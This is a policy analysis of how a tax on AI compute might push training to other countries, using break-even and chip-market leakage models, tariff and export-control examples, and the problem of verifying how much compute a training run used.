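Some restrictions can attract data centres. Many countries limit how companies may send personal data abroad, which gives companies a reason to process it locally. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) tested whether these limits lead to more data centre openings. They tracked openings in 158 countries, 71 of which had adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's privacy law by 2024. They then compared openings before and after each country tightened its rules.

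The stricter rules had no detectable effect on data centre openings in most countries. But in economies with many consumer-facing industries, which rely heavily on personal data, openings rose by about a third. Those countries would have had roughly 22% fewer data centre sites without the rules. The increase was larger where electricity was cheap.

Governments that tighten data rules may also be trying to attract data centres in other ways, such as subsidies, which could produce the same pattern. To check, Kässi and Lehdonvirta looked at cryptocurrency mines, which might benefit from the same subsidies but don't handle personal data, and found no change in openings after the rules tightened. Openings of other data centres had shown no unusual trend beforehand. However, the main results count sites, not capacity, so a small server hall counts as much as a huge campus.

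These rules work because they apply according to whose data a company processes, and its customers don't move when its computing does. In that respect they resemble a carbon charge on imports. They can also increase the computing done at home while reducing the total, since companies that find compliance expensive process less data. Frontier training is less tied to where customers are, because much of its data isn't covered by such rules and a model trained in one country can serve customers in another.

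### Chinese developers in Malaysia

Since 2022 the United States has stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China, but through 2025 Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Malaysian state of Johor was a convenient place to do so. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, already had a data centre there, and by mid-2025 Alibaba had announced plans for its third in Malaysia.

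Press reports give more direct evidence that Chinese companies train models abroad than a data centre in Johor does, because ByteDance also needs computing for its social media apps. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, and they planned to train a model there and take it home. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, still trained in China with chips it had stockpiled.

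These reports show that serious developers can train models in a foreign country while their company and most of their researchers stay at home. Practical obstacles, such as moving the data and trusting a foreign operator, did not stop them. The reports don't establish what share of Chinese training went abroad.

They had an unusually strong reason to go, since they couldn't legally buy the best chips at home at any price. A levy that added a few percent to the cost of training would give a developer much less reason to go to the same trouble. The arrangement also relied on clusters already built in Malaysia, with chips that the United States still allowed Nvidia to sell there.

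## What would a compute levy in one country displace?

In early 2026, few non-specialists had heard of a compute tax. By August, members of Congress had proposed several taxes on AI or its data centres, and Virginia was already taxing data centres' electricity. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes most of the federal proposals, and *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (Williams Mullen, 2026) describes Virginia's tax.

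| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Finance Committee Democrats, August | Gross receipts of data centres in the United States | Low single-digit percentage |
| Salinas bill, August | Electricity used by data centres | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Casar bill, August | Tokens | Rises and falls with unemployment |
| Sanders bill, June | Large AI companies | One-off charge in shares |
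| Virginia, in force since 1 July | Electricity used by data centres | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour |

None of these is a tax on AI training alone. Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* covers any facility that mainly handles data and can draw more than 1 megawatt (MW), so it would also apply to a bank's servers.

The Senate plan would tax receipts, but a company that trains a model in its own data centre sells nothing while the training runs. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would therefore tax the largest companies as if their receipts were at least a site's costs plus a profit margin. Without that rule, the developers with the most compute could train models without paying the levy.

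### Taxing the machines or their output

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes a tax on the stock of compute from a tax on its output. A tax on the stock falls on chips and clusters, so it is a tax on capital. A tax on output falls on tokens, images or other AI services, and works like a sales tax if only final consumers pay it.

Suppose a drug company spends $1 million on compute to search for new medicines. A 10% compute tax adds $100,000 to its costs, so it searches less or charges more for its medicines. If a token tax exempts businesses, the company owes nothing, but someone who pays for a chatbot at home is taxed. Korinek and Lockwood prefer this kind of token tax as long as people consume most of what the economy produces. They would keep compute taxes mainly for a later stage, when autonomous AI systems use a growing share of output for their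 own purposes.

A tax on chips is also easier to escape than a tax on final use, because a company can move its chips abroad, while a tax on final use depends on where the customer is. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a simulated levy on the AI services used in a country raised revenue equal to about 3.7% of output, whether all of the compute was in that country or only a fifth of it.

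A tax on use mostly misses training, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can't sell a model's tokens until they have trained it. According to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, the version that has gained support in public debate is the tax on computing resources, which developers can avoid by training elsewhere.

### Would a levy slow AI or only move it?

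Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, told the Wall Street Journal in May that he supports a compute tax as a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" (article listed in MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *Simon Johnson is quoted in this Wall Street Journal article*, 2026). Korinek and Lockwood's case against the tax doesn't address his reason for supporting it, because they consider only how to raise revenue and leave out taxes meant to change behaviour. They also describe research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which taxing technology that replaces workers encourages companies to develop technology that helps workers instead. The tax stops having this effect once labour has lost most of its value.

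The economist Brian Albrecht quotes Johnson in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026) and agrees that the tax would slow automation. But he objects that it would do so by making everything that uses compute more expensive, including drug discovery and weather forecasting. He adds that legislators would struggle to define taxable compute, that the tax would raise little money, and that a US-only levy would send training abroad.

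*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, similarly argues that a compute tax would hold back American productivity by raising the cost of AI, and that it would push investment abroad while doing little to slow AI worldwide.

These claims weaken each other. If developers can easily train and run their models in Canada, American businesses can keep using them at nearly the old price, so the levy does little damage to productivity. If American businesses do end up paying much more, moving must have been expensive, and the levy has probably slowed AI. A levy can cause some of both harms, but not the maximum of each.

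Leddy quotes the Tax Foundation's warning that ending a tax break for American data centres could drive investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also thinks data centres will go abroad if America blocks them, but he expects companies to build them in America even without subsidies. This implies that a modest rise in cost wouldn't drive companies abroad.

### A break-even rule

A company planning a new cluster can compare the levy it would pay at home with the cost of building abroad. It saves money by moving if:

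t × C > K + d × V + r

- t is the rate of the levy.
- C is the taxable cost of the cluster's compute over its life.
- K is the extra cost of building and running it abroad.
- d is the delay in months.
- V is the value of having the cluster a month earlier.
- r is the cost of legal and security risks.

Suppose C is $60 billion, K is $2 billion, d is six months, V is $1 billion a month and r is $1 billion. Moving then costs 2 + 6 + 1 = $9 billion, or 15% of C, so the company moves only if the levy is above 15%. With no delay, moving costs $3 billion and the break-even rate is 5%.

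Some of these numbers are based on estimates for real sites. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for a 1-gigawatt (GW) data centre comes to about $60 billion over seven years. The value of a month is less certain. Scaling up Phillips-Robins and colleagues' 100-megawatt site gives about $0.45 billion if a month is valued by the lifetime value lost to a month's delay, but nearly $2 billion if it is valued by revenue. The values of K and r are guesses.

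Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Cost of moving | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $9 billion | 15% |
| No delay | $3 billion | 5% |
| Delay of 12 months | $15 billion | 25% |
| A month is worth $0.45 billion | $5.7 billion | 9.5% |
| A month is worth $2 billion | $15 billion | 25% |
| Foreign subsidies worth $4 billion | $5 billion | 8.3% |
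| Levy on electricity only, at 8% of total cost | $9 billion | 188% |

The last row shows how much the threshold for moving depends on the tax base. A levy on electricity would have to nearly triple the price of power before this cluster moved. Salinas's tax would cost a 1 GW site running continuously about $88 million a year, or $0.6 billion over seven years. A 3% tax on $70 billion of receipts, in line with the Senate plan, would cost $2.1 billion. Neither tax would justify moving this cluster, even if an equivalent foreign site were ready immediately.

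A levy can also rise as a share of computing costs without any change in the law. Squire Patton Boggs' *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?* describes a FLOP tax, which charges for each floating point operation, the basic unit of calculation in AI. If the charge starts at 5% of the cost of an operation and better chips then halve that cost, the same charge becomes 10%. Legislators would have to keep lowering the charge to stay below the break-even rate.

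The rule describes one cluster, but a country has many, each with its own break-even rate. If those rates were spread evenly between 5% and 25%, a levy of 10% would make moving worthwhile for a quarter of new clusters, and a levy of 15% for half. Nobody has measured the real distribution. Companies build in the United States today, which shows that moving would usually cost them something, but not how much.

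The calculation also ignores interest and assumes that the levy lasts. Companies would lose money from a delay in the first year or two but pay the levy over seven years, so including interest would raise the break-even rate. Doubts about whether the levy would survive the next election would raise it further.

### Would training go to Canada or the Gulf?

Albrecht expects a US levy to send training to Canada, the Gulf or any other place with cheap power and lower taxes. Canada and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are plausible, since both are among the closest competitors to the United States in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model. But Albrecht doesn't say how high the levy would have to be to cause this. Cheap electricity is also a weak attraction, because power is under a tenth of the cost of a large AI data centre.

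In the UAE, where construction is slightly faster than in America, there might be no delay. With the other starting figures unchanged, a levy above 5% would then be enough to move a cluster. But $1 billion looks like a low estimate of the risks there, because Iran has attacked data centres in the region and Washington could withhold chip licences. If a company saw a 10% chance of losing a site that cost $38 billion to build, that alone would add $3.8 billion to the cost of moving and raise the break-even rate from 5% to about 11%.

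Canada carries much less of that risk, so a lower levy rate might be enough to make a developer move there, if it could find a site with enough power. The most recent threat came on 20 November, when President Trump promised a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad and said that he wouldn't allow one planned in Finland. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no rate, date or method, and had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. Even so, a company planning a foreign site now has to allow for the possibility of such a tax.

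Delays at home, by contrast, make moving abroad more attractive. A developer caught in Texas's permit freeze might lose no time by starting again abroad, so a lower levy would be enough to make it move. ITIF says AI firms have already begun looking for sites abroad because of American opposition to data centres, and names Brazil and Mexico as the newest destinations. Some of the projects that left after a levy would therefore be ones that were leaving anyway, or that the levy and the freeze together had driven out.

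Foreign countries also have limited electricity for data centres. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62 GW of data centre capacity in 2028. If a fifth of that went to the Gulf instead, it would use about 109 terawatt-hours a year, equal to 14% of the electricity the Gulf states generated in 2023. A levy could make moving worthwhile for far more clusters than other countries could connect to their grids.

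When many companies want the same few sites, their owners can charge more. At a levy of 20%, the company in the example would save $12 billion in tax by spending $9 billion on a move, a gain of $3 billion. A landlord in Abu Dhabi who knew this could raise the rent by almost $3 billion. The American treasury would still lose the tax base, but much of the company's gain would go to the landlord. Higher rents would also lead other developers to stay in America and pay the levy.

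Existing clusters are much harder to move. Legal Theory Blog's *Imparato, Avi-Yonah & Sam on Data Centers* (2026) summarises an article on international taxation which argues that AI ties more of companies' value to infrastructure that can't move, nearly the opposite of Albrecht's view. The article's view describes finished data centres well, because their owners have already paid for the buildings and chips, but Albrecht's better describes data centres that haven't been built yet.

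A developer can also leave its chips where they are and rent a foreign cluster for a single training run. Using a 1 GW site for three months costs about $2.1 billion, so a 10% levy would add $210 million. Renting abroad would save money only if outbidding the foreign cluster's current users cost less than that.

Albrecht is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but a levy of 2% or 3% probably wouldn't move much training. A permanent levy of 15% or 20% could redirect a large share of new construction abroad over several years, as far as the power supply there allows.

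### What would increase abroad?

Moving data centres is only part of the leakage. Suppose a US levy reduces compute at home by 20 units. American companies add 8 units at foreign sites, and their foreign rivals add 4. The leakage rate is:

(8 + 4) / 20 = 60%

World compute falls by 8 units. The full effects are:

| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Compute in the United States, the tax base | −20 |
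| Compute used by American companies, anywhere | −12 |
| Compute used by foreign rivals | +4 |
| World compute | −8 |

The last row is the relevant one for someone who wants to slow AI worldwide, while ITIF's concern about American leadership mainly involves the first three. American companies lose 20 units of compute at home and replace 8 of them abroad, so the levy leaves them with 12 fewer. For a levy to do little to slow AI worldwide, as ITIF predicts, the leakage rate would have to be much closer to 100%.

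Rivals could expand if American developers charge more or release new models later. But a foreign developer that spends heavily on training mainly to keep up with American companies could spend less if those companies slow down. If rivals cut 4 units instead of adding 4, the leakage rate would be (8 − 4) / 20, or 20%.

If the levy covered only training, owners might switch 15 of the 20 units to inference, or answering customers' questions, because data centres can use the same chips for both. American data centres would then be almost as busy as before, even though training had fallen by 20 units. Developers could also move training to data centres abroad and bring the inference done there back home. If they did this with all 20 units, the leakage rate for training would be 100%, even though no chips had moved abroad.

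A levy on all compute would remove the reason to swap, since inference in America would be taxed as much as training. The tax authority would also not have to distinguish between the two. That is difficult because developers now do a lot of inference as part of training, when a model produces practice answers and learns from the best of them. Albrecht expects companies to relabel their compute to fit any narrow definition, and the inference done during training would be an obvious candidate.

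Developers could also respond by getting more from each chip. Gordon and Patel note that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Some of this improvement would happen without a levy, but a levy would strengthen the incentive. Foreign rivals could then copy the methods and build better models with the chips they already had, which would make a levy meant to slow AI less effective. By contrast, a carbon price becomes more effective when cleaner technology spreads abroad.

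### Leakage through the chip market

Compute can also increase abroad because a levy leaves more chips for foreign buyers. If American companies order fewer, the price falls and companies elsewhere buy more, just as they burn more oil when another country uses less. The formula for fuel applies here too:

leakage = s·e / (s·e + h)

Here s is the foreign share of chip purchases, e is how strongly foreign buyers respond to the price, and h is how strongly chip makers respond to it. If, for illustration, s is 0.3, e is 1 and h is 0.1, the leakage rate is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, even if no data centre moves.

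In a world that buys 100 chips, Americans buy 70 and everyone else buys 30. If Americans cut their orders by 4, the price falls by 10%. Foreigners buy 10% more, or 3 extra chips, and makers produce 1% fewer, or 1 fewer chip. So 3 of the 4 chips that Americans gave up go abroad.

The foreign share of 0.3 is close to the quarter or so of advanced AI clusters that are outside the United States. The elasticities are assumptions, and they matter a great deal:

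| Foreign response (e) | Makers' response (h) | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 38% |

A low value for h is plausible in the short run. Memory makers can't keep up with demand, and a company that has already built a chip factory will usually run it at full capacity even if prices fall somewhat. While buyers are queueing, the price may not need to fall at all, because the next customer will take the chips. Over several years h should be higher, since manufacturers would build fewer factories if they expected lower prices. The last row covers the case where foreign buyers want more chips but lack the electricity to run them.

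The 75% replaces the 60% in the earlier example rather than adding to it, because American companies' foreign sites and the companies' rivals would get their additional chips from this same market. If the chip market had these elasticities, the increase abroad in that example would be 15 units instead of 12.

Export controls could reduce this kind of leakage. If the United States fixed the number of chips that foreigners could buy, they couldn't buy more when the price fell, and the leakage rate through the chip market would be close to zero. If licences fixed the purchases of only half the foreign market, s would in effect be 0.15 and the rate would be 60%. Both rates are inferred from the formula, and no one has measured them.

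The levy could also lead Washington to loosen its export controls. Chip makers that lost American orders would have a stronger reason to lobby for permission to sell to China, where developers want far more chips than the rules have let them buy. If Washington agreed, the levy would have helped supply the rivals that the controls are meant to hold back. A government that wanted a levy to slow AI worldwide would therefore have to keep its export controls from loosening.

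### A levy by Europe or by one state

The United States is unusually well placed to impose a compute levy. It has about three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters, and it controls who can buy most of the best chips. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff also suggest that America's lead in infrastructure and various non-tax barriers might keep companies from going abroad to avoid the staff's proposed tax, although they leave the treatment of foreign data centres for further study.

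The European Union has neither advantage. It had under 5% of advanced clusters in 2025, so a levy that cut European compute by 10% would reduce the world total by at most 0.5%, even with no leakage. In the chip formula, s would be about 0.95 and the leakage rate about 90%. The EU also couldn't stop data centres in Texas from buying the chips that Europeans no longer bought.

For many companies, building outside Europe is already cheaper and faster. For a move from Germany to the United States, d and K in the break-even rule would therefore both be negative. A company that cared only about cost and speed would leave even without a levy.

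That makes the effect of a European levy hard to predict. The companies that build AI data centres in Europe anyway must have other reasons, such as nearby customers, data protection law or public subsidies. Some of those reasons would still apply under a levy, so Europe might lose few of its existing data centres. It could lose more from projects that were only just worthwhile, including the planned gigafactories, unless governments raised their subsidies to compensate, which would mean subsidising the same companies they were taxing.

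A levy in a single American state would have the most mobile tax base. Moving from Virginia to Ohio requires no export licence, involves no new legal system and might cause only a short delay. If K were $0.5 billion, the delay two months and r zero, moving the same $60 billion cluster would cost $2.5 billion, and the break-even rate would be about 4%.

Virginia's tax is well below that. A 1 GW site that ran all year would pay about $96 million, or 1.1% of its annual cost. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) reports that the state expects to collect the tax for only two years, roughly as long as it takes to build a new data centre. A company that left to avoid the tax would have barely opened its new site by the time the tax ended.

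The tax is also capped at $600 million a year, which data centres would reach by using about 55 terawatt-hours. Virginia refunds anything it collects above the cap, so once the industry reaches it, another data centre adds nothing to the total bill. Even at the cap, the tax recovers less than a third of what data centres save through the state's sales tax exemption, which E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* values at nearly $2 billion a year. If data centres keep coming to Virginia, that will be weak evidence that they would tolerate a net increase in their taxes.

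How much activity a state would lose also depends on what other states do. Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026) reports that by February 2026 legislators in 14 states had proposed at least 27 bills to end or tighten tax breaks for data centres. If many of those states passed such bills, a company leaving Virginia would have fewer cheap places to go.

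The same levy by three different governments would look like this, using the illustrative figures:

| | United States | European Union | One US state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely destination | Canada or the Gulf | United States | Another state |
| Break-even rate | 15% | Below zero for some sites | About 4% |
| Leakage through the chip market | 75% | About 90% | About 90% for a state with a tenth of the world's compute |
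| Power to restrict chip exports | Yes | Very limited | No |

A state may not mind a high leakage rate. If Virginia wants to protect households from rising electricity bills, it helps if a data centre moves to Oregon. A move to Ohio would help less, because Virginia and Ohio share a regional electricity market, and heavy demand in one can raise prices in the other.

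## Could a compute levy reach training done abroad?

A levy on data centres applies only to those inside the country, but a government could instead tax the chips, the company that trains the model, access to domestic customers, or building abroad. Each choice changes what a company has to move or replace to avoid paying.

| Taxable event | Who pays | Easiest escape | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
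| Sale, import or export of an AI chip | The chip's seller or importer | Chips that the charge doesn't cover | America's 25% charge on some chips bound for China |
| Training anywhere in the world by a home company | The developer, with its tax return | Training by a foreign company | The global minimum tax on multinationals |
| Selling a model's services to home customers | The developer, or the platform that sells access | Leaving the market or publishing the weights | CBAM and digital services taxes |
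| Building a data centre abroad | The home company that builds it | Renting from a foreign owner | Sweden's charge on money that investors moved abroad |

### Charges on chips

Only a few companies sell advanced AI chips, so a tax authority could collect a charge on sales without inspecting data centres. If the United States charged for every chip that an American company designed, a developer would pay the same in Texas as in Abu Dhabi. The charge would depend on which company designed the chip, much as France's share tax depends on which company issued the share. To avoid it, a developer would need chips designed by a foreign company, and Huawei makes far too few to replace Nvidia's.

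Servers account for about 60% of the cost of a large site, so a charge of roughly 17% on servers would add as much to the total as a 10% levy on all compute. But a seller can't know whether a buyer will train a model or forecast the weather, so buyers would pay the charge in either case. Chips already in use would not be charged, which would give their owners a reason to delay replacing them. The law would also have to cover chips that are never sold, such as those Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

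The United States already charges for some chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales there. For the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, President Trump asked for 50%, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang suggested 15%, and they settled on 25%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

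The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects its 25% charge on chips bound for China as a tariff on imports. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, and a new licensing rule requires them to pass a security review in the United States before going to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that the tariff is due when the chips arrive from Taiwan. CNAS, a Washington think tank that studies security policy, thinks the review requirement might be partly a way around the ban on export taxes (CNAS, 2026).

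An importer that re-exports goods can often reclaim the tariff, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation that created the 25% charge, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), rules this out. Otherwise, Nvidia could get its money back as soon as the chips left for China. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that the arrangement is an illegal export tax that Congress never authorised, and that companies and states could sue to stop it.

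The tariff is almost the reverse of a home compute levy. A batch of H200 chips worth $1 million incurs a $250,000 tariff if it passes through the United States on its way to China. The proclamation exempts the same batch if it is going to a large American data centre. The tariff also doesn't apply if the batch goes straight from Taiwan to Finland, because it never enters the United States.

Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. If the 25% charge applied to all of those sales, it raised about $600 million. Politics in the US and China also disrupts this trade, so the halt is weak evidence of how buyers respond to a charge of that size.

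The exemption for American data centres covers far more trade. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) puts imports of computer processing units at $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026, and importers paid hardly any tariff on them. The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of the data centre chip market by 1 July, but had not published one by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, plans a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in America.

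A tariff without the exemption would be a substantial compute levy. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act like a 15.6% tax on building data centres, and that it would put about $900 billion of planned American investment between 2027 and 2031 at risk. CCIA, an industry association, opposes the tariff, and its $900 billion includes projects that companies would delay or cancel as well as those they would build elsewhere, so it isn't an estimate of relocation. The 15.6% is plausible, however, given what servers cost. For the $60 billion cluster in the break-even example, the tariff would come to about $9 billion, which is also what it would cost to move.

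In November, the American trade negotiator's office proposed separate tariffs on 14 economies it accuses of building too much factory capacity (USTR, 2026). The draft for Taiwan exempts complete servers, processors and memory chips, according to 羅 (2026). It would tax power supplies, batteries and fans that arrive separately at 15%, or possibly as much as 25%. An importer could avoid the tariff by having those parts installed in the server before it leaves Taiwan. The public can comment until 5 January 2027.

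Export licences affect where companies can train, although they carry no charge. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips in third countries, as ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly did in Southeast Asia. The rule also means that a levy would push fewer American developers to Malaysia or Brazil, because they would need a US licence to equip a site there.

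### Charging a company for all its training

A government could also charge its own companies for training wherever they do it. A developer that would owe $200 million for a training run at home would owe the same for a run in Canada, so it would save nothing by going there. If Canada charged its own levy of $50 million, the home government could credit that payment and collect the other $150 million.

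The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, applies the same idea to profits. If a multinational's subsidiary pays less than 15% tax abroad, the parent company's home country can collect the difference. Compute is harder to tax this way because companies don't publish audited accounts of it. But the company would be under the tax authority's jurisdiction, and the authority could compare the company's return with its chip purchases and its bills for rented clusters.

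To escape the levy, a developer would have to move its headquarters or have a foreign company do the training. American law already makes moving difficult, because the United States generally goes on taxing a company as American if it moves its legal home abroad but its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it. Training through a foreign company is harder to prevent. An American company could pay an independent Canadian developer for the right to use a model, and the American tax authority would have to decide whether the American company had bought a finished product or commissioned a training run.

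Foreign rivals also owe nothing, which limits how much a worldwide charge can slow AI. In the earlier leakage example, a levy reduced American compute by 20 units, American companies added 8 abroad and their rivals added 4. A worldwide charge would remove the tax reason for moving those 8 units. If they all stayed in America, the reduction at home would be 12 and the leakage rate would fall:

4 / 12 = 33%

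That is much lower than the original 60%, but world compute still falls by only 8 units. The treasury gains because it can tax 8 more units. World compute would fall further only if companies gave up some of those units once they couldn't avoid the levy.

### Charging models that enter the home market

A charge on market entry would reach foreign developers as well. Take a training run that would owe a $200 million home levy, by a developer that makes 30% of its sales in the home market. If it trains abroad, it avoids the levy, but the government could charge it for selling access to the model at home, much as CBAM charges for imported steel. The government has to decide how much of the $200 million to charge, and whether to give developers that train at home a rebate for their foreign sales:

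| Policy | Charge if trained at home | Charge if trained abroad | Saving from training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home levy only | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| Home levy and entry charge scaled to home sales | $200 million | $60 million | $140 million |
| Home levy and full entry charge | $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| Home levy, scaled entry charge and export rebate | $60 million | $60 million | $0 |

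The scaled charge is 30% of $200 million, or $60 million. A developer that trains abroad still keeps most of the saving, because one that trains at home pays the levy on the whole run, including the part that serves foreign customers.

Charging the full $200 million removes the saving, but may drive away companies that sell little in the home market. A foreign developer that earned a profit of $40 million there would leave rather than pay $200 million, so the government would collect nothing and home customers would lose the model. If that developer made 2% of its sales in the home market, the scaled charge would be $4 million, and it would probably pay. And if five governments each charged the full amount, a developer would owe $1 billion for a single run.

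The last policy refunds 70% of the home levy, or $140 million, because 70% of the sales are abroad. The developer then owes $60 million wherever it trains. But if the government wants to discourage large runs, the refund makes the levy much less effective, because a developer that doubled the size of its run would pay another $60 million instead of $200 million.

Other countries could restore that force by adopting the same policy. If every country charged according to its share of sales, the charges would add up to the full $200 million, and no developer could reduce the total by moving. The charge's reach therefore depends on how many of the world's AI customers live in participating countries. That would suit the EU, which has few large AI clusters but presumably a much larger share of the customers.

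Governments already know how to collect taxes on foreign digital services. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an IMF working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), describes three ways to collect value added tax on these sales: foreign sellers can register through a simplified system, business customers can account for the tax themselves, and online platforms can collect it. An app store or cloud provider could presumably collect a charge on AI models in the same way.

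Taxing a foreign developer's profits would be harder, because tax treaties generally require a physical presence in the country. Several governments have therefore introduced digital services taxes, which take a percentage of a company's revenue from local users. Hebous and colleagues find that countries with these taxes later imported fewer digital services, which suggests that companies passed the cost on to customers. An entry charge could likewise raise the price of AI at home, even though foreign developers would appear to pay it.

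Trade rules are another obstacle. In 1998 WTO members agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, and later renewed the agreement several times. A charge that applied only to foreign models would look much like such a duty. A government would have a better defence if it applied the same rate per unit of compute to models trained at home.

An entry charge also misses models that a developer never sells. A company could train a model in Abu Dhabi and use it only to write its own software or to help train the next model. Its engineers in California would use the model every day, but there would be no sale to tax.

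### Why is training compute hard to verify?

To set the entry charge in the example, the government must know how much compute the developer used. Without that number, it could tax AI sales at a flat rate, but that tax would give developers no reason to train with less compute.

An inspector at a steelworks can start with the coal and gas delivered to it, because the carbon in them has to end up in the steel, the waste or the air. A model's weights contain no such record. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of training data:

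operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training the same model on 5 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁵, a quarter as many. If the levy on the first were $200 million, the levy on the second would be $50 million. But both models would take up 2 terabytes, and an official who had only the file couldn't tell which amount was due.

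Testing a model gives weak evidence of how much compute its training used, since more training usually makes a model more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same chips, so a very good model may come from an efficient training run rather than a large one.

The inspector could look at the data centre instead. A site with 100,000 H100 chips can perform at most about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But that limit is more than six times the larger run in the example, and the inspector couldn't use it to tell training from serving customers, or one model's training from another's.

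Tax authorities could use default values, as CBAM does for steel, and assume that a developer had used every chip available to it unless the developer proved otherwise. This would give honest developers a reason to open their records. Developers could still rent clusters that the authorities didn't know about. A foreign government might also refuse to let inspectors in, especially if it had attracted the data centre by promising low taxes.

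Developers often build new models from earlier ones, which makes it unclear how much compute a levy should count. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ operations to train a base model and later another 10²⁵ to adapt it for sale. A levy on the adaptation alone would miss about 91% of the compute. If the levy covered both stages and the company adapted the same base model ten times, lawmakers would have to decide whether it should pay for the original 10²⁶ operations once or ten times.

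This question doesn't arise for steel, because a tonne used in one bridge can't be used in another. But a developer can reuse a base model, and can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the large model's abilities without copying its weights.

The difficulty is greatest when a developer publishes its model's weights. CBAM charges the company that imports steel into the EU, but anyone can download a published model, and its developer may earn nothing from customers in the country with the levy. The government could charge companies that run the model for others, but those companies wouldn't know how much compute had gone into training it, and users with enough chips could run it themselves. An entry charge could therefore favour foreign models with published weights over those that developers sell.

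### Conditions on access to the market

The EU's AI Act shows that a government can attach legal duties to a model wherever its developer trained it. The act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, regardless of where they are based. Since August 2025, companies releasing new models have had to document how they trained them and how much compute they used. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries extra safety and security duties, even if its weights are public. Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

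An entry charge could use much of these rules, including their definition of which compute counts. The act's preamble includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

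But developers have less reason to underreport compute under a safety law than they would under a tax. A developer that used 10²⁶ operations gains little by reporting half as many, because both figures are above the threshold. Under a levy, the same false report would save it $100 million on a $200 million bill. The EU would therefore need much stronger checks than it needs now.

Another approach is to check a country's rules instead of each model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries that enforce agreed safety standards. Members would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. The proposal draws on aviation, where international auditors assess how well governments oversee their airlines.

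Trager and co-authors were writing about safety, but countries with a common compute levy could adapt the idea. These countries would let in models from any country that charged the same levy, and would either bar other models or charge the full levy on them. Customs officials wouldn't have to work out how much compute each model used, because the country where the developer trained it would already have done so. Measuring compute would still be a problem, but the people responsible for it would have access to the data centre.

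The members would still need to know whether a country was collecting the levy, since a government could join and then ignore what its developers did. A ban on products that rely on AI could also be very hard to enforce, because a drug company, for example, might use a foreign model to find a medicine and then make the medicine at home. And a ban would stop all home businesses from using a foreign model, whereas a charge would let those that valued it most keep using it.

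Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that chips could occasionally store a small record of the weights they were working on. Developers would keep a detailed log of each training run, and inspectors would check the records on a sample of chips against these logs. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. This could let a tax authority measure the compute used in training without seeing the model, but every major chip maker would have to take part.

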